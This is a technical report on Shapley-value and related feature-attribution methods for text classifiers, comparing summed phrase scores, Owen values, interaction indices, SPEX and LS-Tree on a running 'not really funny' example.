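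There are too few word scores to determine the value function. A value function for n words has 2^n − 1 free values, one for each non-empty subset, and the scores provide only n equations. With three words, there are seven values and three equations, which leaves four values undetermined, the same as the number of sets of two or more words. With 20 words, more than a million are undetermined. A parse tree adds at most 19 phrase scores for a 20-word sentence, but these provide no new information because each is a sum of word scores.

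*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) also concludes, for machine learning models in general, that individual Shapley values can't show whether a model consists of separate effects or complex interactions. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that these values can't be used to assess synergies or redundancies between features.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers an extreme case, a model that multiplies d independent inputs, each with mean zero. Every input gets a score of 1/d of the output, whatever its own value. If the inputs are 100 and 0.01, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5. The shares are equal because the expected output is zero until every input is known, so the only dividend belongs to all of them together. If every word of a sentence has the same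 score, the words may contribute separately and equally, or none of them may have any effect without all the others.

How much a tree of sums leaves out depends on the model. Bordt and von Luxburg measure this by the average number of inputs per dividend, with larger dividends counting for more. A model without interactions scores 1. They found large differences between four kinds of classifier on four tabular datasets. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which classify each case by the most similar cases in the training data, had very high degrees of interaction but tended to be less accurate than a model with no interactions. A classifier's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its words interact.

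To tell models A and B apart, we need their outputs on partly hidden texts as well as the scores. Shapley residuals use those outputs, and Kumar and colleagues present them as a warning against overestimating the insight Shapley values give.

### Shown alone, deleted or summed

There are at least three reasonable numbers for the effect of "really funny" in the running example, and they don't even have the same sign:

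| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown alone | v(really funny) | +7 | What does the model output for these words without the rest? |
| Deletion effect | v(full text) − v(not) = −3 − (−1) | −2 | How much do these words change the output, given the rest? |
| Summed score | 0.5 + 1.5 | +2 | How much of the full text's −3 does the Shapley value assign to these words? |

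"Deletion" here means hiding the phrase with mask tokens. All three results include the dividends of 4 for "funny" and 3 for "really" and "funny" together. They differ in how much of the interactions with "not" they include. Those dividends are −6 for "not" and "funny" and −3 for all three words, which total −9. The phrase shown alone includes none of this −9, and the sum includes −5 of it. The deletion effect includes all of it, because hiding the phrase removes every dividend that involves any of its words.

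Cutting "really funny" from "not really funny" would raise the model's output, because "not" alone is less negative than the full phrase. A reader who sees +2 next to "really funny" may conclude that cutting it would lower the output. The model's output for "really funny" alone is also much higher than +2, so the score doesn't show how positive the phrase is by itself.

The sum lies between the output for the phrase shown alone and the deletion effect if all the interactions across the phrase's boundary have the same sign, but it can lie outside that range if the signs are mixed. Suppose one word of a two-word phrase has a dividend of +6 with a word outside, and all three words together have a dividend of −6. These dividends cancel in the deletion effect, which therefore equals the output for the phrase alone. The sum includes 3 from the first dividend and −4 from the second, so it is 1 lower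 than both. When the rest of the text is a single unit, the unit score is the average of the phrase's output alone and its deletion effect, so it always lies between them.

Inputs with equal scores can also have different effects when deleted. *Shapley Sets* (2023) shows this with the same function that Kumar and colleagues use, x₁ + 2x₂x₃. Every input has a score of 1, but setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 3 to 2, while setting either x₂ or x₃ to zero lowers it to 1.

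Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, tested how common this is on tabular data. For each input, he compares the effect it has by itself with the effect it has when all the other inputs are present. The difference is the input's interaction with everything else. He then gives the input one of six labels:

- Inactive: it has no relevant effect either way.
- Standalone: its effect is about the same with and without the other inputs.
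- Amplified: the other inputs strengthen its effect.
- Redundant: its effect shrinks because the other inputs already do much the same job.
- Gated: its effect shrinks without anything replacing it.
- Reversed: its effect changes sign.

Across eight real datasets and six kinds of model, between 45% and 57% of input pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. The exact percentages aren't very meaningful because the labels depend partly on a threshold for the smallest effect that counts as relevant, but inputs with similar scores clearly often have different roles.

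Oh's method labels single inputs, but we can treat a phrase as one input. "Really funny" is then reversed, since its effect is +7 alone and −2 in the full text. "Not" is amplified, since its effect goes from −1 to −10. "Really" is inactive, with an effect of zero in both cases, but this label is misleading because "really" raises the output by 3 when "funny" is visible and "not" is hidden. We can't see this by comparing only the effects alone and in the full text, while the Shapley score of 0.5 at least shows that "really" has some effect.

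### The case against additive phrase scores

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* that a phrase score should meet two requirements, and that sums of Shapley values meet neither.

Jin and colleagues illustrate the problem with the phrase "not interesting" in a negative text. Hiding "interesting" makes the text less negative, so the deletion effect gives this normally positive word a negative score. Shapley values divide the contribution of "not interesting" between the two words. Neither method shows that the negative meaning comes from combining the words. Jin and colleagues want a tree that shows separate scores for "not" and "interesting", then a clearly negative score for the phrase.

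Their first requirement is non-additivity, which they write as

Φ(G) ≠ Σ φ(i), summed over all words i in G.

A phrase score must be able to differ from the sum of its word scores, but it shouldn't always differ. If the words don't interact, the phrase is worth exactly the sum of its words, and a method that reports anything else is wrong. A difference of zero is evidence that the words don't interact only if the method could have reported a different score.

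The second requirement is context independence, which means that a phrase should get the same score in every text that contains it. This matters because Jin and colleagues measure the effect of combining two phrases by subtracting the score of each phrase from the score of the combination. If one phrase's score already includes some of its interaction with the other, the subtraction gives the wrong answer.

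Summed scores fail this test too. The sum for "really funny" is 2 in "not really funny", but it would be 7 if the text were just "really funny". Subtracting the outputs for "not" and "really funny" alone from the output for the full phrase gives −3 − (−1) − 7 = −9, which is the whole effect of the negation. The same subtraction with summed scores gives −3 − (−5) − 2 = 0.

Jin and colleagues define the context-independent importance of a phrase as

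E[ s(x) − s(x without the phrase) ],

the average deletion effect over all texts x that contain the phrase, where s is the model's output. In practice, they approximate the average by sampling different words around the phrase from a language model.

The result depends on which contexts are common. Suppose "really funny" follows "not" in one text out of ten and occurs by itself in the rest. Its importance is then 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−2) = 6.1. This is the phrase's average effect, which can differ from its effect in a particular sentence. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their requirement turns the task into a form of global explanation, which describes a model's average behaviour. They argue that the tree can still explain a single prediction, because the effect of an unusual context appears higher up, where the phrase combines with its neighbours.

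Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, take a different view of context. They score the importance of a phrase by showing it to the model alone, but they measure the interaction between two phrases with other parts of the text both visible and hidden, because interactions depend on context. (They use an interaction index, a formula that scores the joint effect of a set of words or phrases.)

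The running example supports them. When "not" is hidden, "really" and "funny" have an interaction of 3. When "not" is visible, the same comparison gives

v(not, really, funny) − v(not, really) − v(not, funny) + v(not) = −3 + 1 + 3 − 1 = 0.

So "really" strengthens "funny" only when "not" is absent. A phrase score that ignores context can't show this, and neither can a sum.

The best defence of summing is that it is meant to divide the prediction among the words, not to show how their meanings combine. Any such division has to split joint effects in some way. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* sums the Shapley values of the features from each physiological signal so that the totals still account for the whole prediction and stay on the scale of the model's output. Averaging the values within each signal would lose both properties.

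This seems a good answer for someone who wants to know how much of the output to credit to each part of a review. In the "not interesting" figure, the Shapley values also preserve the phrase's total contribution, and only the split between its words is hard to interpret. But a reader would look to a parse tree to see how small units build up into larger ones. Sums can't show this, because each phrase's score always equals the sum of its parts' scores, with no difference left over to indicate an interaction.

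### Interaction depends on the output scale

Even when a method measures interactions directly, whether two words interact can depend on which output it explains. Suppose a classifier starts with log-odds of 0 and each of two positive words adds 2. The probability of a positive review then rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with one word and to 0.98 with both.

| Output | Neither word | One word | Both words | Dividend of the pair |
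|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
| Decision (1 if the probability is above 0.9) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The classifier is the same in all three rows. The words are independent in log-odds and partly redundant in probability, where the second word has little room left to raise the output. If we explain the decision instead, both words are necessary.

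The dividend also depends on the starting point. If the rest of the text puts the log-odds at −4, the same two words raise the probability from 0.02 to 0.12 and then to 0.50. The second word adds more than the first, so the dividend is +0.28 instead of −0.28.

A tree of sums doesn't show any of this. The two words get 2 each in log-odds, 0.24 each in probability and 0.5 each for the decision. In every case, the tree shows two equal scores that add up to the root's score.

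Changing the scale can also change how features rank in importance. SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* explains that the features that matter most for getting a prediction to 99.9% differ from those that matter most for getting it to 60%. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives formulas for the Shapley values of two standard statistical models, logit and probit, and finds that the values for different outcomes disagree.

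According to a comment in the SHAP library's GitHub issue tracker, adding log-odds is more natural mathematically because it corresponds to adding information, but people have a better intuition for a 10% change in probability. When detecting interactions, using log-odds keeps two words from appearing redundant merely because the probability is close to 1.

Some interactions exist on both the log-odds and probability scales, though. "Really funny" raises the output when "not" is hidden and lowers it when "not" is visible. Converting log-odds to probabilities preserves the order of the outputs, so this reversal appears on both scales. In an additive model, a phrase changes the output by the same amount in every context, so the reversal can't occur. A negation that flips the effect of a phrase is therefore stronger evidence of interaction than two positive words that seem to overlap.

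### An impossibility theorem

Non-identifiability concerns what we can learn about interactions from the scores. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study the simpler question of how the output changes if we change one input slightly. They prove that, under certain conditions, using Shapley values to answer this question can be no better than random guessing.

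One study of clinical trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival. A zero doesn't justify that conclusion. In the two-word text "not funny", for example, "funny" can have a score of zero even though it affects the model's output.

The theorem has three main conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. "Complete" is another name for efficiency. "Linear" means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. This is not the linearity axiom, but Shapley values satisfy both.
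- The input can vary continuously around the example, and the background data includes some values outside the neighbourhood of interest. Bilodeau and colleagues write that the proof would also work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include functions with any given behaviour near the example and straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

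The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the example but have the same score:

1. Choose the behaviour near the example, such as an output that rises with the input.
2. Continue the function outside that neighbourhood with a straight line of any slope.
3. The slope changes the average output over the background data but not the output at the example. By completeness, the score is the difference between the two, so the right slope produces any score we like.
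4. Do the same for an output that falls with the input, and choose the slope that gives the same score.

Linearity extends the construction to models with several inputs. A user who sees only the scores has no way to tell the rising model from the falling one. In formal terms, any test based on the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present and specificity is the probability of ruling it out when it is absent. Both refer to the worst case over all the models in question. A coin flip achieves equality. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the same limit for groups of inputs, so adding up the scores of a group doesn't avoid it.

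The theorem doesn't apply directly to Additive KernelSHAP with mask tokens, because each word then has only two states, visible or hidden. It also doesn't prove that sums conceal interactions, since the models in its proof are sums of one-input functions and so contain no interactions. The scores for those models are misleading because they depend on how the model behaves far from the example.

However, dividends give a similar result for masked phrases. Take any phrase shorter than the full text, with a summed score of Φ. Let one of its words have a dividend of d with one word outside, let there be no other interactions, and adjust the single-word dividends so that all word scores stay the same. Then

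- the output for the phrase shown alone is Φ − d/2, and
- the deletion effect is Φ + d/2.

Since d can be any number, so can the phrase's output when shown alone and its deletion effect. If the sum is 2 and d = −10, the output is 7 and the deletion effect is −3. If the sum is 2 and d = 0, both are 2. Without knowing more about the model, we can't even tell from the sum whether hiding the phrase would raise or lower the model's output.

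These are worst-case results, and the scores may be more reliable for real classifiers, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider averages. For a simple family of one-input models with a randomly chosen coefficient, they prove that using the score's sign to predict whether the output rises or falls gives the wrong answer between a quarter and half of the time.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and tested two tasks on 20 examples per network: predicting whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and detecting whether the output was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example, such as gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. None of the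 datasets was text, and small changes to a pixel or a measurement are different from hiding a word, so the failure rates may not apply to phrase scores.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts this theorem, which it presents as being about complex functions, with its own impossibility result, which shows that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. That contrast seems overstated, because the functions in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof are simple too, even though the theorem requires a rich set of possible models. The more useful difference is that *Sum-of-Parts* also shows that scores for groups of features can succeed where scores for single features fail. This supports scoring a phrase as a group instead of adding up the scores of its words.

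Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For continuous inputs, this can take many model evaluations. They estimate about 20,000 to check, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs. Masked phrases need far fewer because only a few texts are relevant. Once we have the outputs for the full text and the fully hidden one, one more run gives the deletion effect of "really funny". Three more runs, with "really", "funny" and "really funny" each shown alone, give the dividend of 3 that the tree of sums can't show.

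## Which scores take account of the tree or of interaction?

Summed phrase scores use the parse tree only to decide which word scores to add, and the totals can't show whether the words interact. Owen values use the tree earlier, to calculate the word scores themselves. Interaction indices score the joint effect of a set of words directly, without a tree. LS-Tree, a 2019 method, fits word scores to the model's outputs on the tree's constituents and treats a poor fit at a constituent as a sign of interaction.

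### Owen values

The Owen value is a variant of the Shapley value that counts only the orders in which the members of each group follow one another. The calculation is otherwise identical, as *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains. If "really" and "funny" form a group in the running example "not really funny", four of the six orders remain:

| Order | not | really | funny |
|---|---|---|---|
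| really, funny, not | −10 | 0 | 7 |
| funny, really, not | −10 | 3 | 4 |
| not, really, funny | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| not, funny, really | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Average | −5.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

The scores of "really" and "funny" now add up to the phrase's unit score, 2.5, instead of 2.

As a formula, the Owen value of word i in phrase P is

Ow(i) = Σ Σ [ |A|! (g − |A| − 1)! / g! ] × [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(A ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(A ∪ S) ],

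where g is the number of units in the text and p is the number of words in P. The first sum runs over all sets A of other units, and the second over all sets S of words in P that don't include i. Other phrases are always wholly visible or wholly hidden, while P itself can be partly visible.

The match with the unit score holds for every phrase and every model. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) derives it from a second definition that Owen gave, which has two steps:

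1. For each set of words from the phrase, hide the phrase's other words and compute the set's unit score against the other units.
2. Treat these unit scores as the value function of a small game among the phrase's words, and compute the Shapley values of that game.

In the example, the first step gives 0 for "really", 1 for "funny" and 2.5 for the two together. The second step gives "really" the average of 0 and 2.5 − 1, which is 0.75, and "funny" the average of 1 and 2.5 − 0, which is 1.75. These two values add up to 2.5 because of efficiency in the small game.

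Owen values therefore give a phrase its unit score, and the scores of its parts still add up to that score. So they hide interactions, as summed Shapley values do. Subtracting the parts' scores from the phrase's score gives 2.5 − 0.75 − 1.75 = 0 here, and the difference is zero whatever the model does.

Owen values do change the score of a phrase that has no effect as a whole, such as "no less" in the earlier example "no less funny". The Shapley values of "no" and "less" sum to 2, but their Owen values are both 0, and the Owen value of "funny" is 4.

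The Owen value satisfies a weaker symmetry condition than the Shapley value. According to *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025), its axioms include symmetry within groups and symmetry between groups, but two interchangeable words in different groups can get different scores. In the review with three copies of "perfect", any one copy raises the output from 0 to 2.5. If two copies form a phrase, each of them gets 0.625, while the third gets 1.25 because it stands alone in the tree.

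### From one grouping to a whole tree

*A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* (Winter, 1989) extends the Owen value to groups within groups, which is the structure of a parse tree. Each random order is drawn by shuffling the parts of every constituent while keeping the words of each part together. At every level of the tree, a constituent's score is then the sum of its parts' scores, and it equals the score the constituent would get as a single player at the same place in the tree.

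This score can still differ from GrammarSHAP's. GrammarSHAP treats all units on one level as equals and ignores the constituents above them, while Winter's version also keeps those larger constituents together.

PartitionSHAP uses nested groups of this kind in a binary tree. SHAP's documentation calls the results Owen values, though with several levels they are, strictly speaking, Winter values. A user can replace the library's tree with another, such as a parse tree, as long as it is binary.

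For binary trees the calculation has a simple recursive form, which Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, believe they were the first to publish. To score a word, start at the root and go down towards it. At each split, follow the half that contains the word, once with the other half visible and once with it hidden, and average the two results. For "really" in the running example:

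- With "not" hidden, the word adds 3 if "funny" is visible and 0 if it isn't, an average of 1.5.
- With "not" visible, it adds 0 in both cases.
- The average of 1.5 and 0 is 0.75.

The number of model runs depends heavily on the shape of the tree. According to SHAP's documentation, it grows with the square of the number of words when the tree is balanced. A balanced tree of 16 words needs 172 different texts, counting the empty and the full one. If each split takes off a single word, as in [not [really [funny …]]], 16 words need all 65,536 subsets, so the method saves no model runs. English parse trees are often close to this shape.

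The library therefore works with a budget. According to Rashid and colleagues, it always splits the group with the largest total score next, and when the budget runs out, the words in each unsplit group share its score equally. If "really funny" stayed unsplit, each word would get 1.25. Another solution is to sample random orders consistent with the tree, as Enouen and colleagues do for documents divided into paragraphs, sentences and words. This works for a tree of any shape, and one order of a 20-word sentence takes about 20 model runs.

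Sampling also doesn't require a binary tree. The top node of "The time for action is now." has three parts: the noun phrase, the verb phrase and the full stop. A binary tree has to join two of them first, and which two it joins affects the scores. The CoalitionExplainer in the same library allows more control over the hierarchy, according to SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*.

### Word scores that depend on the parser

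Unlike summed Shapley values, Owen values let a parsing error change the word scores themselves:

| Tree | not | really | funny | Two-word phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no grouping | −5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | none |
| [not [really funny]] | −5.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 | really funny: 2.5 |
| [[not really] funny] | −4.75 | 0.75 | 1 | not really: −4 |

The model and its outputs are the same in all three rows. "Funny" falls from 1.75 to 1 when the parser attaches "really" to the wrong word, but every row still adds up to −3. Correcting the tree may also require running the model again, because the calculation then uses other texts.

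So the choice of tree matters more here than for sums. Two 2026 studies examined this choice, but on images and tables rather than text.

Rashid and colleagues compared two binary trees for images. One cuts the image into ever smaller rectangles, as the SHAP library does. The other starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges neighbouring regions, favouring those with similar colours. They applied the same recursive formula and the same budgets of 100, 500 or 1,000 model runs to both trees, so the comparison isolates the effect of the tree fairly well. The colour-based tree did better across seven experiments with different models and datasets. In a separate study, 20 participants each ranked four kinds of explanation for four images. The colour-based tree came first in 51% of the rankings and the rectangular tree in 6%.

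Part of this advantage comes from the budget rather than from better Owen values. One experiment used an artificial linear model that measures how much of the object is visible. For a linear model, exact Owen values equal Shapley values whatever the tree, as SHAP's documentation notes, so any difference between the two trees in that experiment must come from stopping early. A region that follows the object's outline is a better place to stop than a rectangle. This benefit would be smaller for a short sentence, which can often be split into single words.

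*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) also builds a tree by merging image regions, but it merges regions for which the model gives similar outputs. On ImageNet photographs, its explanations overlapped more with the outlines of the objects than ordinary SHAP explanations did (0.34 against 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1). They did worse on a measure based on bounding boxes (0.47 against 0.61). The paper compares different trees directly only through example heatmaps, without overall figures, so this comparison is weaker evidence than that of Rashid and colleagues.

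They also found that, on one table of census data, the correlations between inputs were closer to those between O-Shap scores than to those between SHAP scores. It isn't clear that this is desirable, since a model can use two correlated inputs in different ways.

Zhou and colleagues' rule for a good tree is that if the model assigns a region to a category, it must also assign every larger region around it to that category. This would be a problem for text, because a correct parse tree can break the rule. In the running example, "really funny" is positive but "not really funny" is negative. Their proof that their own trees obey the rule assumes that a merged region's output is roughly the average of its parts' outputs, and negation violates that assumption.

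*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) explains which word a language model predicts next. It uses a dependency tree to restrict the sets of visible words. Each set contains some words from one level of the tree and all the words above that level. If "not" and "really" both depend on "funny", the scores are 4 for "funny", 1 for "really" and −6 for "not". These add up to −1 instead of −3 because the method does not satisfy efficiency.

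Amara and colleagues tested PartitionSHAP and other methods by keeping the highest-scoring half of the words and measuring how much the probabilities of the ten most likely next words changed. With Mistral 7B, PartitionSHAP did slightly worse than random scores on two of three datasets, and sampled Shapley values did even worse on all three. With the older GPT-2, sampled Shapley values did far better than PartitionSHAP. SyntaxShap beat PartitionSHAP every time, but the other methods ranked so differently on the two models that the test is weak evidence about whether trees help in general.

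### Interaction indices

An interaction index asks how much more, or less, two words contribute together than separately. With a set S of other words visible, the joint effect of words i and j is

Δ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

For "really" and "funny" this is 3 when "not" is hidden and 0 when it is visible. The Shapley interaction index averages over such contexts:

I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δ(S),

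where the sum runs over all sets S without i and j. With three words, the two contexts count equally, so the index is 1.5.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) computes the same number another way. The method is to show each of the other words with probability p, take the expected joint effect, and average it over all values of p from 0 to 1. In the example, "not" is hidden with probability 1 − p, so the expected joint effect is 3(1 − p), which again averages 1.5.

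The index also has a direct link to unit scores. Compute the Shapley value of "really" in the text with "funny" permanently hidden, which is 0, and that of "funny" with "really" permanently hidden, which is 1. Subtract both from the phrase's unit score:

2.5 − 0 − 1 = 1.5.

These three numbers are the same as those in the first step of the Owen value. The interaction index is the Harsanyi dividend of that small game, which is the part of the phrase's unit score that neither word contributes alone. The Owen value splits this part equally between the two words.

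Each part should be scored with the other word hidden. Subtracting the ordinary word scores from the unit score gives 2.5 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is too low because those scores already contain some of the interaction. Readers of GrammarSHAP's tree could easily make this mistake, since it shows the ordinary word scores at the bottom and unit scores above them.

Several indices exist because researchers disagree about how to treat larger interactions. The Shapley-Taylor index of order 2 gives each word its own dividend, and gives each pair its own dividend plus an equal share of the dividends of the larger sets that contain it. "Really funny" scores 3 − 1 = 2, because the dividend of −3 for all three words is divided equally among the three pairs. Faith-Shap, which Tsai and co-authors proposed in 2023, extends KernelSHAP's regression by giving the surrogate a coefficient for every pair as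 well as every word.

| Words | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | Faith-Shap, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| really | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| funny | 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| not, really | −1.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| not, funny | −7.5 | −7 | −7.5 |
| really, funny | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total | −10.5 | −3 | −3 |

For single words, the Shapley interaction index is the Shapley value. The Shapley values already add up to −3, so adding the pair scores counts the interactions again. The other two indices divide the output among words and pairs without double counting. Faith-Shap also gives a much better surrogate than KernelSHAP. Its squared errors over the six partly hidden texts add up to 1.5, compared with 60 for KernelSHAP. All three indices give the pair "not" and "really" a negative score, although the two words have no interaction when "funny" is hidden. That score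 comes entirely from the three-word dividend.

An index can also follow the tree if it treats each constituent's parts as the players. "Really funny" then scores 1.5 as before, a mild strengthening. At the root, "not" and "really funny" score −9, a strong reversal that is the whole effect of the negation.

An index still leaves out a lot, because it combines different contexts into one number. "Really" and "funny" interact by 3 or not at all, depending on the context, so a value of 1.5 is wrong for every context. Oh points out that the same interaction value can also arise when either of two inputs is enough and when one input cancels the other. For example, suppose "funny" and "hilarious" each raise the output to 1, and it stays at 1 when both are present. Their interaction is −1. If "funny" raises the output to 1 and "not", which has no effect alone, brings it back to 0, the interaction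 is also −1. In Oh's tests, interaction values alone never distinguished the two situations. Combining them with the scores of single inputs solved most of the problem, so it helps to show both kinds of score.

The computation needed grows quickly with the size of the sets. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a 100-word text has more than 75 million sets of five. Wettenstein and colleagues compute exact pairwise values 4 to 58 times as fast as an earlier method, but only for ensembles of decision trees, which have a structure that makes the sums easy and that transformers lack.

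### Searching for interactions in long texts

For long inputs, a method can search for the few sets that matter instead of scoring every set. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) does this, relying on the observation that most interactions in language models are close to zero. For example, in "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, which makes little sense for either word. SPEX attributes the positive effect to the pair.

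SPEX doesn't search for Harsanyi dividends directly. It writes the output as

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T),

where the sum runs over all sets T of words, including the empty one. Each term changes sign according to whether an odd or even number of T's words is visible. The dividends follow from the coefficients:

m(T) = (−2)^|T| × Σ F(R), summed over all sets R that contain T.

Searching for dividends is harder because the factor of 2 for each word magnifies errors. An error in a coefficient becomes 32 times as large in the dividend of a five-word set. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on dividends failed in practice because it amplified noise.

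The search borrows from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal:

1. Choose masks so that the outputs reveal sums of coefficients. Since few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. Repeat with shifted masks. The sign of the large coefficient changes in a pattern that identifies its words.
3. Subtract the interactions found so far and look for more.

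The number of model runs grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but even short texts need many runs. With the paper's settings, 100 features take about 20,000 runs.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce this by about a factor of ten. They found that large interactions are usually nested, meaning that if a set of three words has one of the largest coefficients, the pairs inside it mostly do too. On 20 examples, more than 80% of these smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns, so ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the outputs and reads the coefficients off the trees. About 200 coefficients are enough to keep nearly all of the accuracy.

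Butler and colleagues tested budgets of 2 to 8 times n log₂ n runs, which is 4,096 to 16,384 runs for a 256-word film review. The same rule would give about 170 to 690 runs for a 20-word sentence, fewer than KernelSHAP's default of 2,088, but they tested no inputs with fewer than 60 features.

One of their models was a DistilBERT classifier of IMDb reviews, the kind of model that Mosca and colleagues explained. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs on new masked inputs 15% to 25% better than the best additive formula they fitted. They left SHAP out of this comparison because Kang and colleagues had found that its scores predicted masked outputs worse than a constant would. SHAP does poorly on this test partly because the random masks hide about half of the words, while KernelSHAP gives such texts little weight and has to match the full text exactly.

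Once we know the main interactions, we can compute every phrase score in this report, including summed scores, unit scores and Owen values, without running the model again. We can also place each dividend at the smallest constituent that contains all its words. In the running example, this puts −1 at "not", 4 at "funny", 3 at "really funny" and −9 at the root. The tree then organises the interactions without affecting which ones the search finds. This is useful for a pair like "never fails", which isn't a constituent in most parses of that sentence.

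ProxySPEX, however, reports the interactions of its decision trees, which can differ from the classifier's if the trees fit it poorly. Fumagalli and colleagues' warning about surrogate trees also applies. A sensible check is to compute the strongest interaction in a phrase from four direct runs of the classifier.

### LS-Tree

Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, use the parse tree to decide which texts to run. The model sees each constituent once, with everything else hidden. LS-Tree then chooses one coefficient ψ(i) per word to minimise

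Σ [ v(G) − Σ ψ(i) ]²,

where the outer sum runs over all constituents G, including single words, and the inner sum over the words in G. Unlike KernelSHAP, the fit has no constraint on the full text and gives every constituent the same weight.

In the running example, the coefficients are −4 for "not", 0 for "really" and 4 for "funny":

| Constituent | v | Sum of coefficients | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
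| not | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| really | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| funny | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| really funny | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| not really funny | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The final misfits are hard to interpret because an interaction at the root also disturbs the fit lower down. "Not" by itself can't contain an interaction, yet its misfit is 3. Chen and Jordan therefore score one node at a time:

1. Fit the coefficients without the node and without any larger constituent that contains it.
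2. Add the node and fit them again.
3. Add up the changes in the coefficients. The total is the node's signed interaction score.

The first fit for "really funny" uses only the single words and gives them coefficients of −1, 0 and 4. These predict 4 for the phrase, but the model outputs 7. Adding the phrase changes the coefficients to −1, 1 and 5, so its interaction score is +2. The new coefficients predict 5 for the full text, but the model outputs −3. Adding the root changes them to −4, 0 and 4, so its score is −5. The change is always proportional to the misfit just before the node is added, which is 3 for the phrase and −8 for the root.

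The scores have the right signs, because "really" strengthens "funny" and "not" reverses the phrase. Their sizes are less meaningful, because the share of a misfit that ends up in the score depends on the shape of the tree. In this example, that share is two thirds at the phrase and five eighths at the root.

Chen and Jordan justify the coefficients through the Banzhaf value, an alternative to the Shapley value that gives every set of other words the same weight:

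β(i) = (1 / 2^(n−1)) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S without i. They present LS-Tree as the natural extension of this value to a game in which we know the outputs only for constituents.

The Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency, which is attractive for phrase scores. If two words merge into one player, that player's score equals the sum of the two words' scores. In the example, the Banzhaf values are −4.75, 0.75 and 1.75, so "really funny" gets 2.5 both as a sum and as a unit. But the property applies to only two players at a time. All three words sum to −2.25, while the full text as one unit has a value of −3. The Banzhaf value isn't efficient, so the root of a tree of Banzhaf sums usually doesn't match the prediction.

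Chen and Jordan's theorem also overstates the link between LS-Tree and the Banzhaf value. Their proof relies on an earlier result that Banzhaf values are the coefficients of the best linear approximation to v over all subsets. That result holds if the approximation includes a constant term, but theirs doesn't. Fitting all eight versions of the running example without a constant gives −4, 1.5 and 2.5, which are not the Banzhaf values. LS-Tree is still a reasonable least-squares summary of the tree, but it doesn't inherit the Banzhaf value's axioms.

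Their main experiment tested whether classifiers detect words that signal contrast or negation. They trained a convolutional network (CNN), a recurrent network (LSTM) and BERT on three sets of reviews, along with a linear model as a control. For each such word, they divided the interaction score of the node where the word joins its neighbours by the model's average score for all nodes. A ratio above 1 means a stronger interaction than average.

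| Reviews | Word | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | not | 1.67 | 1.75 | 1.71 |
| SST | but | 1.69 | 1.50 | 2.15 |
| IMDb | not | 1.05 | 0.96 | 1.62 |
| IMDb | but | 3.44 | 2.22 | 3.39 |
| Yelp | not | 2.29 | 2.17 | 1.38 |
| Yelp | but | 2.45 | 1.71 | 2.45 |

The linear model scored zero throughout, as it should. All three neural networks showed clear interactions around "but", and BERT did not consistently score higher than the CNN. In BERT, the word "not" by itself had ratios of 4.38 on SST, 2.06 on IMDb and 2.11 on Yelp, even higher than those of the node where it joins its neighbours. The model seems to treat "not" as a sign of sentiment in its own right as well as a modifier. Chen and Jordan suggest this is because the word is unevenly distributed between positive and negative reviews.

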